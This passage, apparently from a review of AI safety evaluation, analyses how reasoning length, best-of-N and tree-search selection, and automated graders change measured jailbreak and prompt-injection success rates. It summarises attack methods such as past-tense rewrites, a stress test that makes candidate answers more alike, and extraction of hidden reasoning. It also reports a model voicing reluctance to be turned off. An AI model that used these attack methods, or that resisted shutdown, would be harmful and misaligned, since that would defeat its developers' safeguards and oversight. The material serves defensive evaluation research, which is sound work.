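With 20 successes per level, each average in the last column is uncertain by about a fifth, so the averages for levels 2 to 4 are indistinguishable. The middle column probably makes the high levels look safer than they are, because the prompts tried at level 5 all came from lower levels, where a weaker prompt may be enough, while those tried at level 1 all came from higher levels.

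The benefit also shrinks when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the averages correspond to about 9% per attempt at the lowest level and 4% at the highest. After 25 attempts, the attacker would have a 91% chance of having succeeded at the lowest level and a 68% chance at the highest. After 100 attempts, success would be almost certain at both.

### Where more reasoning did not help

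The main exception in the o1 experiments was ordinary harmful requests. An attacking model had up to 25 attempts to rewrite each request, learning from its failures, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every reasoning length. Often it removed the harmful purpose and asked for general information on the same topic. The grader compared the answer with the original request and counted the attack as successful, although the target model's rules may have permitted the answer.

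Zaremba and colleagues therefore blame a mismatch between the grader and the rules. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because expert human judges assessed the red teamers' prompts against OpenAI's own policies, and the model still failed once in about 23 attempts at the highest effort level.

Putting harmful requests in the past tense raised the success rate of another attack from less than 5% to as much as 25%, and longer reasoning didn't seem to help either. The researchers again considered many of these cases ambiguous, and more reasoning cannot settle what an unclear rule permits, though it can help a model apply a clear one.

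Other exceptions have different causes. Some attacks required the model to do a calculation, such as multiplying the correct answer by seven. With very little reasoning, the model failed to carry out the attacker's instruction, so the attack success rate rose at first as reasoning got longer, then fell. Attackers with direct access to the model's internal inputs remained quite effective even at the longest reasoning tested. An attacker may also try to shorten the model's reasoning, which worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

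Wu and colleagues found a similar division in open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They increased the reasoning budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens and graded only the final answer. QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with the smallest budget and 75% with the largest. The prompt in this test explicitly told the model not to follow instructions in the supplied data, and a longer trace gave it more opportunity to apply that rule. In another test, QwQ-32B avoided revealing a secret in its prompt about 60% of the time with the smallest budget and 80% with the largest. Longer reasoning made little difference to how often the models refused plain harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget.

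### Recognising harm that the prompt does not state

Longer reasoning helped much more when the harmful purpose was hard to see. Fu and colleagues tested requests whose purpose becomes clear only when the model combines information from different parts of a long text. When a text of 64,000 tokens stated the request openly, the 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave safe responses 95% of the time on average. When the models had to infer the request, the average was 42%.

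The researchers varied reasoning effort on OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models. The table gives the share of safe responses.

| Effort | gpt-oss-120b, no added text | gpt-oss-120b, 64,000 tokens | gpt-oss-20b, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% | 7% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% | 60% |
| High | 92% | 63% | 76% |

For gpt-oss-120b, Fu and colleagues also report safe rates across all text lengths of 27.0%, 64.6% and 80.4% at low, medium and high effort. The 27.0% is unreliable because it doesn't fit the table. The tests used three lengths, and the results for the shortest and longest would give an average of at least 28% even if every response at the middle length had been unsafe. The separate results still show a clear improvement with more effort.

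These safe rates are also generous, because the grader scored each response from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as unsafe. A response that provided part of the harmful material could still count as safe.

At low effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote an average of 311 characters of reasoning and failed to recognise the request as harmful in 73% of its responses. At high effort, it wrote an average of 3,884 characters, and this failure rate fell to 13%. The share of responses that warned about the harm but complied anyway also fell, from 20% to 10%. When Fu and colleagues replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones of the same structure, gpt-oss-20b nearly always worked out what the text was asking for. It could evidently combine the information, so the unsafe responses probably came from a failure to judge the result. Fu and colleagues caution that reading traces cannot prove that better judgement caused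 the improvement.

### Models that are safest without reasoning

Jiang and colleagues got almost the opposite result with DeepSeek's distilled R1 models, which learned long reasoning from a larger model. They compared the default with three alternatives. The first inserted an empty reasoning trace, so the model answered immediately. The second inserted a one-sentence trace saying that the model could answer without much thought. The third made the model continue reasoning each time it would have stopped, until it had continued ten times or written 10,000 tokens. The table gives the share of safe responses with greedy decoding.

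| Reasoning | 7B, direct requests | 7B, adversarial prompts | 70B, direct requests | 70B, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 89.2% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| One short sentence | 94.2% | 64.0% | 99.7% | 94.8% |
| Default | 36.4% | 49.6% | 55.3% | 67.2% |
| Extended | 42.2% | 52.0% | 86.9% | 73.6% |

Answers were safest with no reasoning, least safe at the default setting, and in between with extended reasoning. Longer reasoning would therefore appear to make models safer in a study that compared only the default with extended reasoning, and less safe in one that compared only no reasoning with the default.

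The grader read the trace and the answer together, so a response with an empty trace had less text that could be judged unsafe. When Jiang and colleagues graded the two parts separately, 22% of the responses to direct requests had unsafe reasoning but a safe answer. Unsafe traces therefore explain some of the difference, but not most of it. The answer itself was unsafe in about 37% of all responses to direct requests, whereas without reasoning the six distilled models gave unsafe responses to between 0.3% and 4.8% of the same requests.

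Jiang and colleagues suggest that an empty trace prevents the model from writing unsafe reasoning that would lead to an unsafe answer, while a very long one lets it revise its reasoning. When the 70-billion-parameter model skips the trace, its answers may also draw more on the safety training of the Llama model from which DeepSeek built it. But skipping the trace gives up the reasoning ability that makes these models useful.

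Wu and colleagues' flat results for harmful requests are consistent with this. Their smallest budget was 100 tokens, far longer than one sentence, and they graded only the answer. If most of the damage happens early in the trace, comparing budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens would show little of it.

### Does extra reasoning need a robust model?

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei et al., 2025) proposes that the benefit varies because extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. Under this Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), a model that cannot interpret the attacked input cannot apply its rules, however long it reasons. The hypothesis therefore predicts that models with some existing robustness gain the most.

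They tested this on models that read images as well as text. Attackers can make small changes to an image that a person would hardly notice but that make a model misread it. In experiments by Zaremba and colleagues, such images fooled a version of o1 about 46% of the time. According to McDonald and colleagues' reading of the results, the images still fooled it 39% of the time at the longest reasoning shown.

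The table gives accuracy on 200 attacked images for three related models. They differ in how much they had trained on attacked images.

| Training on attacked images | Brief answer | With written reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 44.5% | 6.5 points |
| Light | 56.0% | 65.5% | 9.5 points |
| Heavy | 62.0% | 73.0% | 11.0 points |

McDonald and colleagues stress that only the second and third gains were statistically significant. But the three gains were 13, 19 and 22 images, and the small differences between them could easily be due to chance. In a clearer test, they repeated a protective instruction five times in the prompt and counted how many steps an automated attack needed to succeed. The average rose from 6 to 7 steps for the model without this training and from 25 to 63 for the model with heavy training. The extra computation in this test went into reading a longer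 prompt, not into reasoning.

They also tested a vision model that combines gpt-oss-20b with an image-processing component. Forcing it to reason for longer made it much more robust only after they had trained that component on attacked images.

None of these experiments measured refusals, but results from text models allow a rough comparison. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, extended reasoning raised the rate of safe responses to direct requests by 6 to 15 points for the three smallest distilled models and by 26 to 32 points for the three largest, which were mostly safer to begin with. This fits the hypothesis, although model size may be the real cause. On adversarial prompts, the pattern disappeared and the smallest model gained the most.

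The gpt-oss-120b results can support either side, depending on how improvement is measured. From low to high effort, the model's safe rate rose by 20 points without added text and by 51 points with 64,000 tokens added, so in points it gained more where it was weaker. But its share of unsafe responses fell by 71% without added text and by 58% with it, so in proportion it gained more where it was stronger. Researchers testing RICH on refusals would have to choose in advance which measure to use.

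### Longer reasoning about being turned off

Gema and colleagues also gave models 15 sets of multiple-choice questions about attitudes relevant to AI safety. One set covered the model's attitude to developers turning it off or replacing it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the accepting answer 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% of the time with much more. For OpenAI's o3, the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed between 71% and 72%.

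Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to dismiss the idea that it had any preference about its survival. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop operating and then questioned whether that reluctance was real or simulated.

The 13-point fall is large enough to take seriously, but the researchers chose to examine this set because its trend was unusually clear. Most of the other sets were flat or erratic. With so many combinations of model and question set, a few clear trends could arise by chance, and the clearest would tend to look larger than it is. The questions also measure what a model writes about an imagined situation, which is weak evidence of how it would act if someone tried to turn it off.

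The result is still a reason to test at several reasoning lengths, because a test of Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched off would not have shown the change.

### When someone can read the reasoning

When Wu and colleagues graded the reasoning traces instead of the final answers, longer reasoning made every kind of result worse. As the token budget grew from 100 to 16,000, the share of a 14-billion-parameter R1 model's traces that contained no material from a planted instruction fell from about 90% to less than 20%. The share that did not reveal a secret fell by about 60%. For harmful requests, the share of safe traces fell by 20% to 40% across the models.

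The method largely determines the direction of this result. With budget forcing, the first 100 tokens of a trace come from the same distribution regardless of the budget. A longer trace includes everything the shorter one would have, so a secret is at least as likely to appear in it. The experiment adds a measurement of the increase, which is considerable.

How much unsafe content in a reasoning trace matters depends on what the attacker wants. If a secret appears in a visible trace, it has leaked even if the final answer leaves it out. An attacker can also use instructions for causing harm that appear in a visible trace. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who plants an instruction usually wants to control the final answer, so there may be no harm if the model considers the instruction in its trace and then rejects it.

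Hiding the trace solves only part of the problem. Models increasingly use software tools while they reason, and an action taken halfway through has real effects whatever the final answer is. In a simulation where Phi-4-reasoning had no real tools and only wrote the calls as text, it avoided unsafe calls 100% of the time with a budget of 100 tokens and about 87% of the time with 8,000. Hidden traces can also leak. In a public competition, participants extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

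### More chances to notice harm and more chances to go wrong

Each step of reasoning gives a model another chance to recognise a harmful request and another chance to settle on answering it. A simple calculation shows how this can produce opposite results. Suppose that at every step an undecided model has a probability h of deciding to refuse and a probability g of deciding to comply, and that it never changes its mind. If it is still undecided when the reasoning ends, it gives an unsafe answer with probability u, as it would have without reasoning. After L steps, the chance of an unsafe answer is

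u(1 − g − h)^L + [g / (g + h)] × [1 − (1 − g − h)^L]

The table uses h = 1% and g = 0.1%. The last column gives the chance that at least one step in the trace contains something unsafe, assuming each step has an independent 0.1% chance of doing so.

| Steps | Unsafe answer if u = 60% | Unsafe answer if u = 1% | Trace with an unsafe step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1% | 0 |
| 10 | 55% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
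| 100 | 26% | 6.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 63% |

The same reasoning makes the first model safer and the second less safe, because both approach g / (g + h), or 9.1%. This resembles the difference between gpt-oss-120b, which was unsafe 88% of the time at low effort in long texts, and the distilled R1 models, which were almost always safe without reasoning. But this calculation cannot explain why the R1 models became safer again with extended reasoning. To explain that, the chances of noticing harm or going wrong would have to change during the trace, or the model would have to be able to reverse an earlier decision.

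The last column follows Wu and colleagues' argument about exposed reasoning. It uses the formula for repeated sampling, 1 − (1 − p)^L, with L as the number of steps instead of attempts and p as the risk at each step. Unlike separate responses to the same prompt, which can be independent, each step of a trace depends on everything the model has already written. The argument still holds without independence if the risk at each step never falls below p, but that is doubtful too. Once a model has written that it must refuse, the chance of an unsafe next step may be close to zero, and top-p sampling may remove the unsafe tokens.

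Unsafe reasoning can likewise make further unsafe text more likely. When Jiang and colleagues separately graded responses to direct requests, an unsafe trace was followed by an unsafe answer 61% of the time, compared with 4% for a safe trace. Part of that gap must come from differences between prompts and models, since some produce both unsafe reasoning and unsafe answers. Still, the two rates would be about equal if the safety of the answer were independent of the safety of the trace.

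The length of a model's reasoning is also a poor measure of how many chances it has to make an answer safer or less safe. A model that repeats one consideration for 5,000 tokens gains few new chances to notice harm. Earlier studies that Fu and colleagues cite found that reasoning can also weaken a model's attention to the harmful part of a request.

### Whether longer reasoning makes answers more alike

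A reasoning model's final answers vary partly because its traces vary. The probability of an answer is the average over all possible traces:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(trace | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, trace)

A longer reasoning trace has more points where two samples can diverge, which could make the answers more varied. But different traces can also reach the same conclusion, as when two solutions to a math problem give the same number. Longer reasoning could therefore either increase or decrease the diversity of answers.

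When responses to a single prompt are judged safe or unsafe, reasoning length affects how often the verdicts agree by changing how often responses are unsafe. If each response is unsafe with probability p, two independent samples get the same verdict with probability p² + (1 − p)². Reasoning that lowers p from 30% to 5% raises agreement from 58% to about 91%, while reasoning that raises p from 1% to 20% lowers agreement from 98% to 68%.

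Jiang and colleagues drew five responses per prompt under each reasoning condition, so their results allow a rough check of how often a model gave both safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt. The share of all responses that were safe, minus the share of prompts with five safe responses, equals the share of responses that were safe but whose prompt also produced an unsafe one. A larger difference means the model gave mixed responses more often. The table averages this difference over the six distilled models.

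| Reasoning | Direct requests | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 5.9% |
| One short sentence | 6.2% | 12.3% |
| Default | 24.6% | 17.5% |
| Extended | 26.2% | 19.3% |

Verdicts were much more mixed with default reasoning than without reasoning, mainly because models gave safe responses to nearly everything when they didn't reason. Extending the reasoning beyond the default changed little. The remainder rose in eight of the 12 combinations of model and prompt set and fell in four, and both prompt sets were small. These verdicts also cover the reasoning trace, so some of the disagreement may not appear in the answers.

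Safety verdicts do not show whether the answers differ in meaning. When Karouzos and colleagues switched off reasoning in the Olmo 3 Think models, the models did not regain their lost diversity, but the experiment did not compare different reasoning lengths.

Gema and colleagues compared the shortest and longest traces that models wrote for logic puzzles. In the shortest, the models worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest they often tried one hypothesis after another and doubted correct deductions. The models could approach the same puzzle in either way. But two very different traces can end in the same answer, and a tester who counts them as two failure modes will overstate how many the test found.

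A direct test would sample the same number of responses to each harmful prompt at several enforced reasoning lengths, remove the reasoning traces, and count the kinds of unsafe answer at each length. It would also need to compare equal numbers of unsafe answers, because a length that produces more unsafe answers will tend to produce more kinds of them.

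## Choosing one answer from several candidates

Some products generate several candidate answers to a prompt and show the user only one, whereas a tester who samples repeatedly looks at every response. The safety of the answer the user sees therefore depends on the selector (the rule or model that picks it) as well as on the model that writes the candidates.

### Scoring, voting and searching

In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N independent candidates, a scoring model rates each one, and the software returns the highest-scoring one. The scoring model is usually a reward model like those used in RLHF. Testers and attackers use the same procedure but keep the most harmful candidate.

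Voting returns the most common answer and needs no scoring model. It works best when answers are short and easy to compare, such as numbers. A vote strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. If each of eight candidates has a 10% chance of complying with a harmful request and otherwise refuses, a majority vote with ties broken at random selects a compliant answer about 0.3% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, the vote selects a compliant answer 71% of the time.

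Tree search builds new candidates from earlier ones. In one version of Monte Carlo tree search, the model writes an answer, criticises it and writes several improved versions, which a judge model rates. The program decides which version to explore next by comparing

average rating + √(ln(visits to the parent) / visits to this version)

where the second term favours versions that the search has tried less often. After a fixed number of rounds, the software returns the revision of the original answer with the most visits. These candidates are not independent, because a revision can inherit the faults of the answer it started from.

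### When diversity protects and when it harms

Suppose each of eight candidates is unsafe with probability 0.1. The table shows how often the user gets an unsafe answer under three kinds of selector.

| Candidates | Always avoids unsafe answers | Ignores safety | Always prefers unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight independent answers | 0.000001% | 10% | 57% |
| Two independent answers, four copies of each | 1% | 10% | 19% |
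| Eight identical answers | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Suppose a model generates eight candidates independently, each with a 10% chance of being unsafe. A selector that always avoids unsafe answers fails only if all eight are unsafe, which has probability 0.1⁸. A selector that always prefers unsafe answers fails if at least one is unsafe, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. If the candidates were identical, either selector would fail 10% of the time, the same as a single response. Diversity therefore lowers the failure rate with the first selector and raises it with the second.

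A scoring model that rewards detailed, helpful replies may rate a harmful answer above a refusal, even if its developers didn't intend this.

Tests of single responses may give the wrong failure rate for a product that selects among several. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same model as GPT-5.5, run with a setting that uses parallel compute. OpenAI generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for Pro, but tests Pro separately when it judges that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. If a product picks one of several candidates, its failure rate is sure to match the single-response rate only when the choice doesn't depend on safety or the candidates are all equally safe.

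Outside safety, diversity usually helps. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain theoretically why drawing candidates from varied prompts improves best-of-N. In *Revisiting Test-Time Scaling*, Chung, Hsiao and colleagues (2025) observe that models optimised for reasoning often produce less diverse outputs, which limits the benefit of extra candidates.

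### A stress test that makes candidates more alike

In *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (ICML 2026), Nahin, Askari and colleagues argue that systems of this kind become much less safe when their candidates become less diverse. Their stress test rewrites a harmful request over 25 rounds. Early rounds favour prompts whose candidates resemble a compliant reply, and later rounds increasingly favour prompts whose candidates have low entropy, meaning more similar wording.

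The experiments used 520 harmful requests and mainly four open models. The selectors were best-of-N, with N set to 2, 8 or 16, and a small tree search with three children per answer and three rounds. The table compares the stress test with AutoDAN, an earlier attack that evolves prompts in a similar way but does not aim to reduce diversity. Best-of-8 used PairRM, a scoring model trained on general human preferences.

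| Model | Best-of-8, AutoDAN | Best-of-8, stress test | Tree search, AutoDAN | Tree search, stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 99.6% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.3% | 97.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8% | 46.5% | 83.1% | 96.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.9% | 92.6% | 90.4% | 98.9% |

The stress test was clearly stronger against Llama and Gemma, while the other two models failed almost every time under both attacks. Four more models, including Llama 3.1 70B, failed more often under the stress test. Any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a successful attack, so some of these answers may be harmless.

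Tree search was less safe than best-of-8 for every model and both attacks. One possible reason is that a model asked to improve a refusal treats the refusal's unhelpfulness as a fault and corrects it.

Two scoring models trained on safety data reduced the stress test's success rate against Llama from 46.5% to 27.0% and 30.1%. For Gemma, one reduced it from 92.6% to 86.8%, but the other raised it to 95.6%, so a scoring model trained to detect harmful text evidently does not always select safer answers.

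Drawing more candidates did not help either. As N increased from 2 to 16, the stress test's success rate rose from 35.7% to 47.3% on Llama and from 90.5% to 93.6% on Gemma. If the selector reliably avoided unsafe answers and the candidates varied, those rates should have fallen steeply.

Prompts that succeeded on the open models also worked on closed ones, most often on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Prompts developed on Llama had the highest success rate against OpenAI's o3-mini, at 34%. The researchers used the developers' ordinary APIs, so the transfer may show only that the prompts make models more likely to comply, not that a selection step failed.

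### Whether low diversity caused the failures

The stress test both steers the candidates towards compliance and makes them more alike. The steering appears to have caused most of the failures. Gemma failed on 90.5% of the requests when PairRM chose between two candidates. Even if PairRM had always preferred the unsafe one, at least 69% of the candidates must have counted as unsafe to produce that rate. Making candidates alike can reduce a good selector's chance of finding a safe one, but it cannot raise the share of them that are unsafe.

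Nahin and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for the role of diversity. Entropy was 2% to 5% lower in successful attacks than at the start, and its correlation with the success rate ranged from −0.61 to −0.84 across the four models. But the lower entropy could be a result of the attack's success rather than its cause, since candidates become more alike when a prompt turns a mixture of refusals and compliant answers into compliant answers alone.

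The ablations don't separate the two effects. The researchers tried three schedules for shifting the emphasis from steering to low diversity, but all three included both, and the results were almost identical. They also don't report the success rate for a single response to the same prompts, though that comparison would be easy to make. If best-of-8 returned unsafe responses less often than picking one candidate at random, the selector would still be reducing harm. If the two rates were equal, either the candidates would be too similar for the choice to matter or the selector would not favor safe ones. Comparing prompts with equal shares of unsafe candidates but different diversity could then distinguish these two explanations.

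### How more candidates can mislead a scoring model

A scoring model makes errors, and picking the highest of many scores favours candidates that the model has scored too high. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a 2023 study found that best-of-N performance typically rises and then falls as N increases. This is called over-optimisation, also known as reward hacking.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a system with two imperfect models. A filter rejects candidates that look unsafe, and a scoring model ranks the rest. If the filter misses a few unsafe answers and the scoring model rates some of them very highly, drawing more candidates makes the system increasingly likely to choose an unsafe answer.

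They illustrate this with an artificial example. Of all candidates, 39% are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe but pass it, and the filter rejects the rest. The safe ones have a true quality of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2. Each score is the true quality plus a random error, which has a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe ones. A score above 1.6 therefore requires an error of four standard deviations for a safe answer but only 1.4 for an unsafe one. Safe answers are 39 times as common as unsafe ones among the candidates that pass, but unsafe answers are about 65 times as common as safe ones among those that score above 1.6. With one candidate, 2.3% of the answers the system returned were unsafe. With 8,192 candidates, 99.96% were.

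In a test with real models, Wachi and colleagues drew 256 responses from Qwen 2.5 7B to each of 714 harmful prompts. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and ranked the same candidates with each of two scoring models, Beaver and Skywork. A separate classifier judged whether the chosen answer was unsafe.

| Scoring model | Unsafe answers at N = 1 | Unsafe answers at N = 256 | Only unsafe candidates passed | Unsafe candidate outranked a safe one |
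|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The last two columns divide the N = 256 failures by cause, with small rounding differences. Because the candidates, filter and safety labels were the same, only the ranking can explain why extra candidates made the system less safe with Beaver and safer with Skywork. This comparison is much better evidence about selectors than the stress test, although the classifier that supplied the labels also makes mistakes.

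These percentages exclude cases in which no candidate passed the filter and the system declined to answer. Such cases become rarer as N grows, so if the percentages were measured over all prompts, the increase with Beaver would be at least as steep, and the decrease with Skywork would be smaller or might disappear.

### Selecting safer answers, and what it costs

One remedy is to rely less on the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses soft best-of-N, which picks a candidate at random but makes higher-scoring ones more likely. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that this helped modestly in robot-control models, and no single setting worked best for every kind of error.

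Wachi and colleagues' version, constrained pessimistic sampling, first filters the candidates and limits their scores to a fixed range. If m candidates pass, candidate i gets the probability

max(0, (rᵢ − λ) / β) / m

where rᵢ is its limited score, β controls how strongly scores matter, and the program sets λ so that the probabilities add up to 1. With β at 1 and four candidates scoring 3, 2, 2 and 1, λ is 1 and the probabilities are 50%, 25%, 25% and 0. Best-of-N would pick the top candidate every time.

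The limits on the scores also limit how often the user can get an unsafe answer. If the range is 4 and β is 1, no candidate is more than five times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random choice among those that passed the filter. If 1% of passing candidates are unsafe, the user gets an unsafe answer at most 5% of the time, however large N is. But the method cannot detect unsafe candidates that the filter missed, and it loses some of the benefit of a good scoring model. With Skywork and 256 candidates, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N.

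Filtering candidates takes as much compute as best-of-N with the same number of candidates. At N = 256, with up to 512 tokens each, the system may generate 131,072 tokens for one reply, and it must also run the filter on every candidate. A smaller N can also improve safety. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) subtracts a penalty for estimated harm from each score and reports over 90% safe responses with ten candidates, compared with 60% for an earlier safety-training method.

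Generating more candidates also makes a filtered system decline to answer less often. Suppose the filter wrongly rejects 30% of the answers to a harmless prompt, independently each time. With one candidate, the user gets no answer 30% of the time, and with eight, less than 0.01% of the time. Now suppose that every candidate for a harmful prompt is unsafe and the filter catches 99% of them, again independently. A single candidate gets through 1% of the time, but with 100 candidates, at least one gets through 63% of the time. No ranking method can help then, because every remaining answer is unsafe. The main experiments by Wachi and colleagues used only harmful prompts, so they don't show how many harmless requests the filter would block.

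### Why different models may fail together

Developers could draw a product's candidate answers from several models, hoping that the models make different mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested this with 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they took the cases where at least one was wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. They corrected this rate so that 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

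They then checked whether shared errors could be predicted from 50 responses by each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, taken from the *Artificial Hivemind* project. They measured difference with a compression program, which saves more space when compressing two texts together if the texts share patterns. They removed the part of this measure that depended only on which characters the texts contained.

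Shared errors averaged 0.167 for the model pairs that the compression measure rated most similar and 0.086 for those it rated least similar. Grouping the pairs by embedding distance instead gave averages of 0.141 and 0.139, so choosing models whose answers differ in meaning would have done little to avoid shared errors. The compression measure was more useful, but its rank correlation with shared errors was a modest −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and embedding distance. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce.

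Tieman and Markou studied wrong answers to benchmark questions, not unsafe responses, and did not test whether combining dissimilar models makes a system more reliable. But the prompts that transferred from Llama to closed models suggest that models share some safety failures too. If two models each give unsafe answers to 10% of prompts and their failures are independent, both will fail on 1% of prompts. A correlation of 0.1 between their failures would raise that to 1.9%, so even a perfect selector would have no safe answer to choose on nearly twice as many prompts.

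## Graders, settings and attempt counts in published safety evaluations

A grader that judges almost every response correctly can still misjudge many prompts when each is sampled many times. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.5% of safe responses, independently each time. If all N responses to a prompt are safe, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.995^N, which is 0.5% for one sample, 4.9% for ten and 39% for 100. A model that never failed would therefore appear to have an ASR@100 of 39%.

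Graders also miss unsafe responses. If a response is unsafe with probability p, the grader flags it with probability

TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

where TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of unsafe responses it catches and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of safe ones it wrongly flags. The table assumes a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 0.5%.

| Chance that one response is unsafe | True chance of a failure in 100 samples | Chance that the grader flags at least one |
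|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 44% |
| 1% | 63% | 73% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 99.0% |

A grader that misses a fifth of unsafe responses has about the same effect as drawing 80 samples instead of 100, which hardly matters for a prompt that fails often. False alarms distort results most on prompts that fail rarely or never. For fewer than 5% of safe prompts to have any false alarm at N = 100, the grader can wrongly flag only about one safe response in 2,000. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need nearly 6,000 known safe responses without a false alarm to be confident that the grader's error rate is that low.

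If one flagged response fails a prompt, a grader that wrongly flags 0.5% of responses will wrongly fail about 39% of prompts after 100 samples each, assuming it is equally likely to err on every prompt. If it instead errs half the time on 1% of the prompts and never on the others, its average error is still 0.5%, but it wrongly fails only 1% of the prompts. Repeated text also reduces wrongful failures, because a grader that always gives the same verdict on the same text has only one chance to err on 100 identical refusals. A higher temperature produces more distinct texts for the grader to misjudge, so some of the extra failures that testers find at high temperatures may be grading errors.

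### Three success rates from one experiment

When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, their three graders disagreed widely.

| Grader | What counts as a success | Requests with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | Any response without a listed refusal phrase | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | A risk score above 0.5 for one response, which another model selects | 80% |
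| Qwen3-30B with a written rubric | A score above 0.5 for the highest-scoring response | 50% |
| Informal reading by hand | One author's judgement | About 42% |

The keyword result is less alarming than it looks, because even if only 5% of the responses lacked every listed phrase, there would be a 74% chance that all 50 requests counted as successes.

The rubric comes from StrongREJECT, a benchmark designed to recognise jailbreaks that produce nothing useful. The grader decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

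(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is the rating for specificity and c is the rating for convincingness. Two ratings of 3 give exactly 0.5, which does not count, while a 4 and a 3 give 0.625, which does.

Some of the 5,000 responses were incoherent text that contained words from the request. Keyword matching counts such text as a success because it contains no refusal. Under the rubric, the grader must treat a response without relevant content as a refusal, which probably explains much of the gap between 100% and 50%. But the grader must also choose the higher rating when in doubt. This has little effect on a single response, but more when only the highest of 100 scores counts.

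Coherent responses can mislead graders too. One attack in the main benchmark translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the responses back into English. Across three models, keyword matching counted the attack as successful in 96% of cases, the classifier in 63% and the rubric in 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 responses that the classifier's selector had chosen for one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only repeated the request in English, apparently because the model had treated the task as translation.

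The rubric was not always the strictest grader. For an attack that hides requests inside nested science fiction, the classifier found no successes in 150 cases, while the rubric found 56. Without reliable labels for individual responses, nobody can tell which grader was more accurate.

### What a second look can repair

Re-grading the flagged responses takes little work because there are few of them. In a test with 100 safe prompts and 100 samples per prompt, the grader with a 0.5% error rate produces about 50 false alarms among 10,000 responses. A person can read all 50 and correct the apparent ASR@100 of 39% that they cause.

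A second automated grader helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it rejects 90% of the false alarms, the apparent ASR@100 falls to about 5%, but if it rejects only half of them, the figure is still 22%. Running the same grader again corrects random errors but not a systematic weakness, such as counting any text without an apology as compliance.

Rereading the flagged responses cannot reveal the unsafe ones that the grader missed. To find those, the tester has to read a random sample of the unflagged responses. Even if a sample of 300 contains no unsafe responses, as many as 1% of the unflagged responses could still be unsafe, or 100 in 10,000.

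Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether usable fragments in an incoherent response are suppressed behaviour or a by-product of heavy sampling, and a grader cannot settle the question. They also warn that a specific and convincing answer can be wrong, so a tester who wants to measure danger may need an expert to check whether the instructions would work.

Developers have also had to correct graders. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 63% of the time within 100 attempts. Anthropic later published 16.5% for the same model and number of attempts, after working with Gray Swan, the security company behind the benchmark, to correct grading errors. Anthropic had also dropped attacks that came directly from the user, so the lower figure isn't evidence that the model had become safer.

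### One model, from 0% to 79%

Developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, which are documents released with a model. The best examples of results broken down by number of attempts are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads during a task, such as a web page or an email. The attack succeeds if the model follows the hidden instructions.

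Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 contains two tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from earlier attempts. The model operated a computer through its graphical interface in one test and wrote code in the other. The table gives the results with extended thinking, in which Claude reasons at length before it answers.

| Setting | 1 attempt | At least one success in 200 attempts |
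|---|---|---|
| Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, with safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Coding, with or without safeguards | 0% | 0% |

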